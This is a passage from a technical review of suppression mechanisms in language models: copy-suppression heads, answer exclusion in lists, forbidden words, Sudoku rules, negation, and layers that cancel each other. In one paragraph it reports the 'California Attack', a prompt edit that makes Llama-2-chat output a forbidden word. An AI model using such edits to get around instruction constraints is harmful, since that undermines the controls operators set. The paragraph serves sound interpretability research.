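They first split the head's output at each position by the earlier token it came from. They kept the contributions from the 5% of those tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the others with their averages. From each contribution they kept, they then took only the part that lowers the source token's own logit. In "All's fair in love and", this leaves only the part of the contribution from "love" that lowers the logit for "love".

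To score the result they used KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. If $D_{\text{CS}}$ is the average divergence from the model's normal predictions under this ablation, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the divergence when mean ablation removes the head's whole direct effect on the logits, then

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{CS}}}{D_{\text{mean}}} = 76.9\%$$

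So the stripped-down head disturbs the model's predictions only 23.1% as much as removing the head's direct effect would. The remaining 76.9% measures how much of that direct effect the stripped-down head preserves, not how often the head suppresses copies. It excludes the head's influence through later layers, though most of the head's effect on the loss is direct. In the 1% of predictions where the head matters most, the share preserved rises to 88.1%.

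By other measures, the same ablation preserves 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% when the researchers count the size of each change regardless of direction. Their ablations also preserve more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though none scores as high as head 10.7. A score of 50% would therefore be weak evidence that a head does copy suppression.

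The ablation also keeps the head's real attention weights for the tokens it retains, so it doesn't test whether the prediction alone can produce that attention. In a stricter test, the researchers recomputed each attention score using only the predicted token's direction. This explained 25% of the effect. Adding related tokens and a fitted adjustment for each vocabulary token raised that to 61%. The rule describes what head 10.7 writes much better than how strongly it attends. McDougall and colleagues say they can't predict when the head will suppress a token or by how much.

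### Why the same head lowers the right name

Copy suppression lowers a token that is already predicted and appears in the text, whether or not the prediction is correct. In the name-completion task, the name movers in layer 9 raise the logit of "Mary", which is in the text. Head 10.7 therefore attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, as it does for "love" in the proverb, but not by enough to change the model's answer.

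Both negative heads normally attend more to "Mary" than to the first "John", and the researchers confirmed that the name movers cause this. When they replaced what the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from prompts with three unrelated names, the gap in attention fell to 0.08 for head 10.7 and to almost zero for head 11.10. Removing the name movers therefore also lifts the suppression, which complicates ablation experiments.

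Copy suppression also explains the "anti-induction" heads found in earlier work. When a random sequence repeats, these heads lower the token that an induction head would predict. That token already appears in the text, so a copy-suppression head will lower it. McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several model families on how much they did this and how much they lowered the right name. Among heads that did both, the two scores rose together, and head 10.7 was near the top on each.

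A third case comes from prompts that assert something false, where the model can either repeat the false answer or give the true one. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) found that in GPT-2 Small, several heads promote the false answer, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 oppose it. Ablating both reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) suggests that these two heads may suppress any copying from the prompt, including of true statements, rather than detect falsehoods. The evidence from web text and from "Mary" favours this explanation, and both heads attend mainly to the false answer in the prompt, as copy suppression would require.

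Similar heads exist in other models, but less is known about them. In a 2023 preprint, McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK test on every head in GPT-2 Medium. Two heads stood out, both among that model's three most negative heads on the name task. The published version reports copy-suppression heads in Pythia models of up to about 6 billion parameters and in Llama-2 7B and 13B. Those in Llama-2 have much smaller effects on the logits, possibly because larger models spread the job over more heads. On the name task, Llama-2's heads did not divide clearly into those that raise the right name and those that lower it.

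### Why models might learn such heads

A head that often lowers the right token can still reduce the average loss. If the model gives a token probability $q$ and the token turns out to be right in a fraction $p$ of such contexts, the expected loss changes with the token's logit $\ell$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]}{d\ell} = q - p$$

Lowering the logit slightly therefore helps whenever $q$ is greater than $p$, that is, whenever the model is overconfident.

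As an invented example, suppose a model gives a copied token 90% probability in contexts where that token is right 70% of the time, and gives the other 10% to the only alternative. Its average loss is 0.76. A head that subtracts 1.35 from the copied token's logit lowers its probability to 70% and the average loss to 0.61. The head makes the prediction worse in 70% of these contexts, but the average loss still falls because confident mistakes add so much to it. Head 10.7 does something similar on web text, where it worsens almost as many predictions as it improves but reduces the loss overall.

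McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why training produces negative heads:

- They correct overconfidence. In GPT-2 Small, head 10.7 spreads probability over more tokens and reduces overconfidence, while most other heads do the reverse.
- They cancel naive copying. A word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, so early heads may learn to copy words too readily.
- They correct a side effect of using one matrix to embed and unembed tokens, which makes each token tend to predict itself.

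(The paper also says that removing head 10.7's direct effect makes an overconfident model underconfident. That contradicts its own measurements and is probably a slip.)

The first two theories are hard to separate, since a model that copies too readily will be overconfident about copied tokens. The calibration measurements show what the head does in a trained model, but McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that it may have formed for a reason other than this benefit. The third theory can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models use separate matrices and still have copy-suppression heads, although weaker ones.

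McDougall and colleagues did not test any of the three theories on models in training. For the copying theory, they suggested checking whether negative heads appear at the same time as copying. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that name movers and copy-suppression heads emerge after similar amounts of training in Pythia models of different sizes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) follows copy-suppression heads through the training of four Pythia models, but it tests only for association, without intervening on training. Neither study can show that copying causes suppression to develop.

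### A stage of training when copying wins

A model that learns to copy before it learns to suppress should copy the wrong thing for a period during training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found such a period in Pythia models, again using prompts about Mary and John. They measured how often the correct name had a higher logit than the repeated one, so chance is 50%.

Pythia-160m starts near 50%, falls to 31.7% after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and later rises to nearly 100%. Pythia-410m falls to 29.3% and Pythia-1b to 36.3%. Dahiya and Blondin call this lowest point the floor. Nine more training runs of the 160m model, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, also fall below chance. Meanwhile, the model's loss on ordinary text keeps improving.

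At its lowest point, Pythia-160m gives "John" an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%. Its top prediction is neither name on almost 99% of prompts, so the failure is that it ranks two unlikely names in the wrong order.

Information at the second "John" hurts the model's predictions early in training, but the finished model depends on it. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at that position, over a few early layers, with activations from a prompt that has a third name there. When the logit difference was at its lowest point in training, this raised the average from −0.75 to +0.20, in favour of "Mary". At the end of training, it lowered the average from +3.79 to −0.33. Random vectors of the same size had almost the same effect.

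To find the cause, the researchers looked for heads whose replacement helped the model predict the correct name, and fixed the list before measuring any results. It contained 21 heads in Pythia-160m, 17 in Pythia-410m and 22 in Pythia-1b. They replaced each head's output with a control mean, the head's average output at the final position over many prompts with no repeated name. These prompts shared no names or sentence templates with the test prompts. They did not use the head's output on another single prompt because it might bring in a competing name, which could itself lower "John".

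This replacement raised the logit difference by 0.80 in Pythia-160m, 0.29 in Pythia-410m and 0.38 in Pythia-1b. In Pythia-160m, the effect was far larger than for any of 200 sets of similar heads from the same layers. In a separately trained model of the same size, the gain was only 0.18, and the best comparison set did about as well. Under a stricter measure, which also required the correct name to gain on an unrelated third name, the improvement was clearly above zero only in the released 160m and 410m models.

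The result shows that these heads favour the wrong name, but they might do so without copying it. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the value vectors that the heads read at the first "John" with vectors from a prompt that had a different name there. They left the second "John" unchanged. In Pythia-160m, John's logit fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's logit rose by 2.3. The larger models showed the same pattern with smaller changes. The heads' output follows the name they read, so they are copying it.

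They also found that two mentions of a name together raise its logit by less than the sum of their separate effects, so the model does not give the name an extra boost because the mentions match.

### Suppressing heads that mature later

For each fully trained model, Dahiya and Blondin then replaced each head's output with its average and picked the head whose replacement most reduced the model's preference for the correct name. They traced that head back through training to the point where its effect was lowest.

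| | Pythia-160m | Pythia-410m | Pythia-1b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 8.9 | 12.12 | 11.0 |
| Attention to the second "John", floor → end of training | 1% → 93% | 6% → 34% | 1% → 53% |
| Direct effect on John's logit, floor → end | −0.03 → −6.22 | −0.01 → −2.10 | −0.03 → −7.27 |
| Logit difference at the end, normal → head replaced | 3.79 → 1.13 | 3.09 → 1.34 | 3.23 → 1.63 |
| Logit difference at the floor, normal → with the mature head | −0.75 → 0.85 | −0.70 → 1.88 | −0.54 → 0.98 |
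| Share of the total improvement recovered | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

At the floor, these heads barely attend to the second "John" and have almost no direct effect on the logit for "John". In Pythia-160m, this changes abruptly. One thousand steps later, head 8.9 gives the second "John" 85% of its attention and has begun to lower that logit. The model still prefers the correct name on 78% of prompts when the head's output is replaced, so the head is only part of the finished mechanism.

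The last two rows come from the transplant experiment. The researchers copied the head's final query, key, value and output weights into the same head at the floor and left the rest of the early model unchanged. This made all three models prefer the correct name on average, and recovered 35 to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training brings. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads instead recovered at most 11%. Multiplying the immature head's output by 16 still left the model below chance, so the head has to learn a different computation rather than strengthen its early one. In Pythia-410m, also transplanting the mature weights of eight heads that promote the correct name raised the recovered share to 88%.

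These mature heads suppress the wrong name, whereas GPT-2 Small's negative name movers suppress the right one. The difference arises partly because Dahiya and Blondin selected heads whose removal damages the right answer, which excludes heads that mainly work against it. McDougall and colleagues found that Pythia models also contain heads like the negative name movers.

Both types could follow the same rule and differ only in which name the earlier layers predict. This is untested for the Pythia heads. They may attend to "John" because the name is repeated, as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small do, rather than because earlier layers predict it. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first MLP layer's output with its output on a prompt without the repetition, head 8.9's attention to the second "John" fell from 93% to 68%. This suggests that the head's attention depends partly on repetition,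 but most of it remains unexplained.

The order of development also appears in two separately trained GPT-2 models. At step 1,500, both prefer the repeated name, and replacing the head that will later suppress it changes almost nothing. By the end of training, the same replacement worsens the result by 1.9 logits in one model and 1.5 in the other. The evidence is weaker for OLMo-1B, a model from another family, because individual heads were not traced. Replacing its activations at the second mention helps slightly early in training and hurts greatly later.

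The reason copying develops before suppression is less clear. Dahiya and Blondin trained tiny transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98% of the sequences, the model had to repeat the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol matched the first and the answer was the middle one. All ten runs fell below chance on these exceptions during training. A common copying rule with a rare exception is therefore enough to produce a dip, but these runs don't show that copying causes suppression to develop. The training data might produce the same order without a causal link between them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change how copying develops during training and measure the effect on suppression.

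## Heads that rule out candidates the task excludes

Copy suppression does not depend on whether a token is correct, but many tasks rule out particular answers. The model may have to avoid a city it has already listed, a word the user has forbidden, a digit already in a Sudoku row, or Madrid when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" Copy suppression would be enough for some of these tasks, but in others the excluded answer never appears in the text, so the model has to exclude it another way.

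### Answers already on the list

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) studies how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. After "Beijing", the model has to name another Chinese city. It could redirect heads before they write, as the S-inhibition heads do in the name-completion circuit, so that nothing promotes Beijing again. Or it could promote every Chinese city it has learned and then lower the scores of those already listed.

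Both models do the latter. Yan and Jia applied direct logit attribution to each layer's attention and MLP outputs at the position just before each answer. In the middle layers, attention mainly raises the logit of the country's name. From the middle layers onwards, the MLP layers raise the logits of all three answers, including any the model has already given, much more than attention does. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowers the logits of answers already given and raises those of new ones. The MLP layers' contribution to the answers already given falls at about the same depth.

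To see which earlier tokens cause these changes, they developed a method called Token Lens. For a set of tokens $T$, such as those that spell "Beijing", it adds up what all the heads in a layer read there and write at the final position $i$:

$$a_T = \sum_h \sum_{j \in T} a^{h}_{ij}\, x_j W^{h}_{OV}$$

Direct logit attribution on $a_T$ then shows which tokens the layer raises or lowers because of what it read at "Beijing".

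MLP layers don't attend to other positions, so Yan and Jia tested them with a knockout. They set the attention weights from the final position to $T$ to zero in every layer and ran the model again. If an MLP layer writes $m$ normally and $m'$ after the knockout, the effect of $T$ on its contribution to token $w$ is

$$D(w) = \text{logit}_w(m) - \text{logit}_w(m')$$

The two methods gave these results:

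| Source of the information | Attention (Token Lens) | MLP layers (knockout) |
|---|---|---|
| The subject, such as "China" | raises the subject in middle layers, lowers it from about layer 28 | raise the answers, lower the subject in late layers |
| Answers already listed | lowers them in late layers | lower them from about layer 27, raise new answers |

Yan and Jia conclude that attention starts the suppression and the MLP layers amplify it. The evidence for attention's role is stronger than the evidence for amplification. A negative $D$ means that an MLP layer gives "Beijing" a lower logit when the model can read the list, but the layer might be subtracting from the logit or just adding less to it. The knockout also cuts off the list in every layer at once, so it doesn't show that the MLP layers respond to the late attention layers in particular. The MLP effect even seems to begin slightly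 earlier than the attention effect, though both depths are approximate.

The listed answers matter to the prediction. When the researchers added noise to those tokens and then restored the original activations of selected components, the probability of the right next answer rose by up to 0.55. They didn't report a more direct test, which would be to remove the late suppression and count how often the model repeats an answer.

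The division of work between individual heads is less clear. Most heads raise some of the four tracked tokens (the subject and the three answers) and lower others. A head counts as promoting if it raises any of the four well above its layer's average, and as suppressing if it lowers any well below that average. Heads that promote more often also suppress more often, and Yan and Jia suggest that recall and suppression may not be independent. But under these definitions, any head that strongly affects these tokens will tend to score high on both.

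Copy suppression could account for most of this. By layer 28, the MLP layers have promoted the listed answers, which are already in the text. The late attention layers also demote the country's name, which is in the text too and which attention promoted earlier. No head would need to represent the rule that a list shouldn't repeat itself. A prompt that asks for the same city twice would help distinguish the two explanations. The study uses one prompt template per model and topic, and it covers only lists that the models got entirely right, so it doesn't show what goes wrong when a model repeats an answer.

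### A forbidden word

An explicit ban gives the model a reason to exclude a word that has nothing to do with repetition. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, told Llama-2-7b-chat to complete a fact truthfully without using a certain word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word was either the right answer, "California", or a harmless one such as "Florida". Forbidding the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. (The researchers kept only facts for which the ban cut the odds at least a hundredfold.)

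They divided the model into 1,057 components: the embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. They took each component's output from the prompt that forbids the right answer and put it into the final sum for the matching prompt that forbids a wrong answer. The other components kept their original outputs, so this measures direct effects only. Replacing the 35 strongest suppressors (28 heads and 7 MLP layers) was enough on average to produce the full effect. The count was 36 in the 13-billion-parameter version and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

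As the researchers replaced more components, in order from the strongest suppressors to the strongest opponents, the suppression rose above its normal level and then dropped back sharply at the end. So some of the other 1,022 components also suppress the forbidden answer, while others support it, and the two groups roughly cancel.

The strongest heads share some features with copy suppression. The top ten give the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, compared with 0.9% for the other heads. Their OV circuits tend to lower the logit of whatever token they attend to. They also attend more to the forbidden word when it is the right answer, which the model would otherwise predict.

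The heads otherwise differ a great deal. The strongest one, 18.9, gives the forbidden word 57% of its attention. Wang and colleagues took this head's query from a prompt that forbids the right answer and matched it with the key of a different forbidden word. The attention stayed close to its original level ($R^2 = 0.84$), so the head seems to attend to whichever word the instruction forbids. For the next strongest, 27.29, the agreement was much weaker ($R^2 = 0.35$), so its attention probably depends more on the word itself. Head 31.27 ranks twelfth but gives the forbidden word only 0.04% of its attention. The researchers could not fully explain the attention of any of these heads.

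The suppression can be triggered by mistake. Head 27.29 tends to attend to "California" even when the instruction forbids something else. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model completes the bridge prompt with "California" 96.3% of the time. Changing "You are an obedient assistant" to "You are an obedient assistant from California" lowered this to 17.7% and made "San Francisco" the top answer. Restoring the strongest suppressor's output from the unaltered prompt raised "California" to 37.3%. Restoring the outputs of the top three heads raised it to 59.9%, and also restoring those of the top four MLP layers raised it to 94.3%.

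The researchers call this the California Attack. A similar change worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, but they found none that worked on the largest model, which they had studied in less detail. In the altered prompt, "California" appears in the text and is the answer the model would otherwise give. These are the two conditions for copy suppression. At least part of this filter therefore does not depend on whether the instruction excludes the word.

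*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* raised a similar doubt about the GPT-2 Small heads that oppose false statements in a prompt, suggesting that these heads may suppress any copying. Wang and colleagues found a case in a larger model where suppression lowers the score of a true answer, though the forbidden-word instruction was still in the prompt and may have contributed.

### Digits that would break a rule

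In Sudoku, each row, column and 3×3 box of a 9×9 grid must contain every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on written-out solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. The model completed 97.5% of new grids correctly.

Each token in this model names a cell and a digit, such as "row 1, column 1 is 5". That token rules out "row 1, column 7 is 5", a different token that may never have appeared in the text. To enforce the rules, a head has to read one placement and lower the scores of tokens that put the same digit in conflicting cells, rather than only lowering the score of the token it read.

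The unembedding makes this easier because tokens that share a row and a digit have similar vectors (a cosine similarity of about 0.2), and those that also share a box are more similar (0.37). A head can therefore lower the logits for 5 across a whole row by writing in one direction.

Many middle-layer heads work in a similar way. Each attends mainly to one box or to a group of three rows, columns or boxes. One head, for example, attends to three neighbouring columns. If a column already contains a digit, the head lowers that digit's score in every cell of the column, and otherwise raises it.

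The head also raises wrong digits, because a digit missing from the column may already be in the cell's row or box. The other heads correct this. Take an empty cell whose row contains 1, 2 and 3, whose column contains 4, 5 and 6, and whose box contains 7 and 8. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three checks subtracts 2 from the logit of a digit it finds and adds 2 to the logit of one it doesn't. The row check then raises every digit from 4 to 9, though only 9 is legal. Across all three checks, 9 gets +6 and every other digit gets +2. No single check could identify 9, but together they give it a probability of 87% among the nine digits.

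To test the suppression, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three heads with their averages at the point where the clues end. They then measured the logits of illegal placements, meaning those that would repeat a digit:

| Layer (counting from one) | Region the head covers | Change in illegal logits there | Change in a region it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
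| 5 | rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| 6 | the central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

So each head suppresses illegal placements only in its own region, which is good evidence that the suppression follows a rule of the task. The effects are modest compared with the logit of the model's preferred placement, which averages 16.8 at that point, and several heads sometimes cover the same region. The table also omits the other half of what the heads do, which is to raise absent digits, and it doesn't show whether the model makes more illegal moves without the heads.

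A stronger intervention suggests that the combined signal has a large effect on the model's choices. The researchers found directions in the residual stream that encode whether a digit is present in a given row, column or box. They edited the residual stream along these directions to indicate that the digit the model was about to place was already in the target cell's row, column and box. Doing this in layer 4 cut the logit of that placement by about 25 and changed the model's choice in more than 99% of cases.

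The final MLP layer contains 91 neurons that each respond when one particular cell has only one legal digit left. Such a neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for that cell by almost the same amount, including the eight illegal ones. This is harmless because, just before this layer, the right digit already ranks first among the cell's nine digits in 98.8% of cases.

On 1,000 boards with two such cells, removing the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill lowered the correct placement's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, and slightly raised the logit for the other cell's placement. The attention heads therefore help rule out digits, and these neurons determine which cell to fill. The final MLP layer helps the model reach the right answer without suppressing any wrong digit within the cell.

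### Answers excluded by "not"

"Madrid" doesn't appear in "What is not the capital of Spain?", so no head can attend to it and lower its score. The model has to work from "not", "capital" and "Spain". It might promote Madrid and then subtract it, promote it less in the first place, or promote another answer more strongly.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) compares two of these possibilities, suppression and construction, in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For a prompt such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", suppression means promoting animals and then demoting amphibians. Construction means building a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes other animals, such as mammals.

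Early attention layers carry information about "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier can detect from the residual stream at that word whether the prompt is negated. Attention around layer 14 then carries the result to the final position. When the researchers restricted the attention layers there to reading only the first and final tokens, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply.

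For each attention layer from 10 to 18, they then listed the ten tokens it raised most and the ten it lowered most, and had another language model label them. In more than 80% of examples, at least one layer raised a token related to the negated phrase as a whole ("solid" for "not gas", or "America" for "not in Asia"). In just over 30%, at least one layer lowered tokens related to the excluded concept, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe". Both counts peaked at layer 14. The researchers conclude that the model both constructs the meaning of the negated phrase and suppresses the excluded concept, but relies mainly on construction.

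That seems likely, but the percentages don't measure the relative strength of the two effects. They are the share of examples with at least one matching token, and matches are easier to find for some concepts than others. "Not in Asia" covers most of the world's place names, far more than "in Asia" does. The study also didn't remove the two effects separately.

Other evidence for construction comes from later MLP layers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits an activation into a few recognisable parts) and found features that promote suitable alternatives, such as "Windows" for operating systems that are not open source. The tokens that these features suppressed most strongly rarely made sense. But the researchers searched about 20 examples by hand and found interpretable features in only eight.

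Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, looked more closely at how the original answer loses support, mainly in Gemma 3-12B-IT. Some middle-layer heads normally attend to "Spain" and write information that favours "Madrid", but under negation they attend to "Spain" less. When the model successfully gave a different answer, head 31.13's attention to such tokens fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. If the content it reads there stays the same, those tokens contribute about a quarter as much to its output. Separate interventions on the attention weights and on the content at those tokens showed that most of the effect on the answer comes from the weights.

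The head promotes Madrid less, which Yoon and colleagues call suppressing the original answer. It doesn't have to subtract anything from Madrid's logit, so this is closer to what S-inhibition heads do to name movers than to copy suppression.

Other heads attend more to words such as "the capital of" and support many answers of the right type. MLP neurons promote particular answers within that type, such as Paris among cities. To test these components, the researchers ran the model on the negated prompt but replaced the components' outputs with those they produce without "not". The last column below shows what share of negation's effect on the gap between the two answers each change reversed, on average.

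| Change made on the negated prompt | Log-probability of original answer | Log-probability of alternative | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore what head 31.13 reads from answer-related tokens | +0.13 | −0.03 | 0.8% |
| Restore five heads | +3.44 | −2.34 | 21.4% |
| Restore 256 neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 | 24.7% |
| Restore both sets | +4.94 | −4.55 | 35.2% |
| Double the neurons' change | −8.26 | −1.06 | −28.2% |

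Random sets of heads and neurons reversed 2.1% and 0.1%, so the selected ones matter. But head 31.13 has very little effect by itself, and the five heads include some that support the answer type. The table is therefore weak evidence that reduced attention to "Spain" is the main cause of the change. All the selected components together account for only about a third of the change.

Suppression can be hard to separate from promotion, as these neurons show. Doubling their change makes the original answer much less likely, which Yoon and colleagues interpret mainly as suppression. But an answer's log-probability also falls when the logits of competing answers rise. Here the chosen alternative became less likely too, so other answers must have become more likely. Only the separate logits would show how much of the effect came from a reduction in the original answer's own logit.

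Experiments that locate important components can leave the same ambiguity. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used activation patching on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as it chose between short-term and long-term options. Among the MLP layers, 31 and 35 had the largest effects. A large effect alone doesn't show whether a layer raises the chosen option or lowers the rejected one.

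Although the two negation studies use different terms, both find that "not" mostly reaches the final position through other words, carried there by middle-layer attention. Both also find that the model promotes alternatives as well as reducing support for the excluded answer. They differ on how that support falls. Zhou and colleagues report attention outputs that actively lower support for the negated concept, while Yoon and colleagues report heads that retrieve the original answer less. These findings need not conflict, since a model could do both and the studies used different models and prompts.

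They also agree that models respond to "not" even when they get the answer wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right one of two answers on only 50.5% of negated prompts, yet adding "not" moved the logit difference in the right direction 97.4% of the time. Yoon and colleagues took questions that eight models had answered correctly without "not" and negated them. The models repeated their original answers in 37 to 71% of cases.

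Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to later attention layers that promote familiar associations, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". Blocking those layers from attending to earlier words raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 67.8%, the best result among the starting layers they tried. Yoon and colleagues instead found that the correction itself is weaker in failed cases. Head 31.13's attention to the answer-related tokens fell only to 17.2%, about twice its level in successful cases. Removing the selected heads' contributions from those tokens still left 94.9% of the repeated answers unchanged, whereas doubling the neurons' change left 58.6% unchanged.

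The neurons can also cause the failure, because they tend to favour the same candidates whatever the original answer was. A preference for Paris helps when the model has to avoid Madrid, but pushes it towards the wrong answer when the question is "What is not the capital of France?"

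## Neurons and layers that cancel what earlier ones wrote

A layer may cancel an earlier layer's output, even a correct one, by adding the negative of that output to the residual stream. The stream has a fixed number of dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components free up space by erasing information that later layers no longer use. If that information also raised a token's logit, erasing it removes the increase.

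### A head whose output disappears

Researchers found this kind of erasure in gelu-4l, a small transformer with four layers. They tracked the output of head 0.2 with a projection ratio:

$$r = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

Here $b$ is the head's output and $a$ is the residual stream at some later point. The ratio is about 1 if the output is still there at full size and 0 if nothing remains in its direction.

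Across 300 texts from the training data, the median ratio was about 1 after head 0.2 wrote and stayed there until the end of layer 1. It fell to nearly 0 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of those heads (2.2 to 2.7) write against $b$, with a combined median ratio of −0.90.

To test whether the six heads respond to head 0.2, the researchers subtracted its output from the content that the layer 2 heads read, without changing where they attend. Most of the erasure stopped. The experiments did not identify which components use the output before it is erased. Head 0.2 resembles heads that carry information about position, so the layers in between may need its output for that information.

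Direct logit attribution gives a false picture of head 0.2. It shows the head promoting "bottom" over "top" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", and "State" over "University" after "I went to university at Michigan". But feeding the head unrelated text of the same length left these scores almost unchanged, so they can't reflect the content of the prompts. The researchers had deliberately picked tokens that line up with the head's output.

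Suppose, with invented numbers, that attribution credits head 0.2 with +2 for "bottom" over "top". The six erasing heads would then together get about −1.8, leaving +0.2. Anyone reading the scores separately would see one head promoting "bottom" and six suppressing it, although hardly any of the promotion reaches the logits.

The same cancellation appears on ordinary text. Over about 30,000 positions, the researchers compared the scores of head 0.2 and the six heads for the model's top two predictions. Head 0.2's scores had a correlation of −0.72 with the part of the six heads' output that comes from reading head 0.2, but only −0.16 with their whole output, probably because the six heads also do other work.

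These heads can act as a filter by cancelling a spurious promotion. But they would cancel a helpful one just as readily, and "bottom" is the right answer to the cupboard prompt.

MLP layers may erase head outputs too. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". They approximated each MLP layer's output in GPT-2 Small as a weighted sum of the incoming residual stream, a constant vector and the outputs of the heads in the same layer. A negative weight on a head means that the MLP layer writes in the opposite direction to that head.

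In layer 9, ten of the twelve heads had negative weights. Most were small, but head 9.11's was −0.64. Head 9.8, which copies the country's name to the final position, had a weight of +0.08. Lv and colleagues conclude that the MLP layer amplifies the useful head and erases others, which makes the useful head stand out. A weight of +0.08 is weak evidence for that conclusion. The weights also come from a fit to 225 prompts about 15 countries, so they show which outputs vary together but not what the MLP layer would do if a head's output changed.

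### Neighbouring layers that write against each other

Patrawala and colleagues looked for whole layers that oppose each other. For each layer, they added up everything its attention heads and MLP neurons wrote at a token. They then measured the cosine similarity between these sums for every pair of layers and averaged it over about 100,000 tokens of text.

In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tend to write in opposing directions, with an average similarity of about −0.2 and some pairs reaching −0.4. Layers further apart mostly write in unrelated or similar directions. The opposition is strongest in the first two thirds of each model. It is absent in GPT-2 and in Microsoft's Phi models.

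A similarity of −0.2 can come from different kinds of cancellation. If both layers write vectors of the same length, the later one might shrink everything the earlier one wrote by 20%. Or it might completely remove the components that hold 20% of the earlier vector's squared length and leave the rest unchanged. Either way, only 4% of the later vector's squared length lies along the earlier vector, and most of what the later layer writes is not cancellation.

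To check that the values weren't due to chance, the researchers compared them with two null models:

- For independent random vectors in $d$ dimensions, cosine similarity averages 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In Llama 3.1 8B, $d$ is 4,096, so the standard deviation is 0.016 and a similarity of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below average.
- Real layer outputs are less varied than random vectors, with 80% of their variance in 500 to 800 dimensions. The researchers therefore also compared neighbouring layers' outputs at different tokens. The average was −0.004 and the standard deviation 0.033, which puts −0.1 about three standard deviations below average.

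Both null models treat the layers as independent. But each layer reads a residual stream that contains the previous layer's output, so beating the null models shows only that the two outputs are related.

The opposition develops during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent pattern 5% of the way through training. By 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, the opposition had begun to appear in the middle layers, and it then strengthened and spread. Two OLMo 2 models followed the same course. These measurements used a single text of about 500 tokens, though longer texts reportedly made little difference.

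MLP layers seem to do most of the cancelling. Their outputs oppose both the previous layer's MLP output and the attention output just before them. Attention outputs also oppose the previous layer's MLP output, but they tend to reinforce one another.

#### Does the later layer respond to the earlier one?

Patrawala and colleagues showed that a layer responds to what the previous layer wrote. In the later layer's input, they replaced the earlier layer's output $a$ with $(1+\alpha)a$, varying $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. As $\alpha$ increased, the later layer's output opposed $a$ more strongly, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed $a$ altogether ($\alpha = -1$), the later layer sometimes wrote in the direction of $a$ instead, which may be a form of self-repair.

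They then used the layer's Jacobian $J$, which describes how its output changes when its input changes slightly, to find out which parts of $a$ the next layer cancels. If the input changes by $\Delta$, the residual stream after the layer changes by approximately

$$\Delta + J\Delta$$

The researchers took the eigenvectors of the symmetrised matrix $\tfrac{1}{2}(J + J^{\top})$. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the layer multiplies the change by $1 + \lambda$. It removes the change if $\lambda = -1$, leaves it alone if $\lambda = 0$ and increases it by 50% if $\lambda = 0.5$.

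For each pair of layers, the analysis covered the 50 eigenvectors that captured most of $a$. In 50 cases where the layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues clustered around −1, with a second group around 0.5. In 50 cases without opposition, they clustered around 0. The later layer therefore seems to cancel some parts of the earlier layer's output and reinforce others.

But these 50 directions account for only a little over 15% of the variance of $a$. The Jacobian also describes small changes, while the cancellation involves the whole output. Even where an eigenvalue is −1, the layer might be moving information to another direction rather than deleting it, because symmetrising the matrix hides anything the layer writes in other directions.

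#### Proposing and rejecting

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. At the end of "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might use the context to remove the first two. If they are right, much of the opposition would be the kind of filtering this report describes. They say they have not tested this idea.

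Some of their other results are consistent with this. Opposition is more common at numbers, punctuation and line breaks, whose meaning depends on context, than at words such as "sustainability". The number of opposing pairs of layers also rises by about one for every 1,000 tokens into a text. But some of the highest-scoring tokens, such as "Jul" and "Today", each appear exactly 100 times in the 100 documents, with the same number of opposing pairs each time. They probably come from an identical header, in which case each token should count as one observation.

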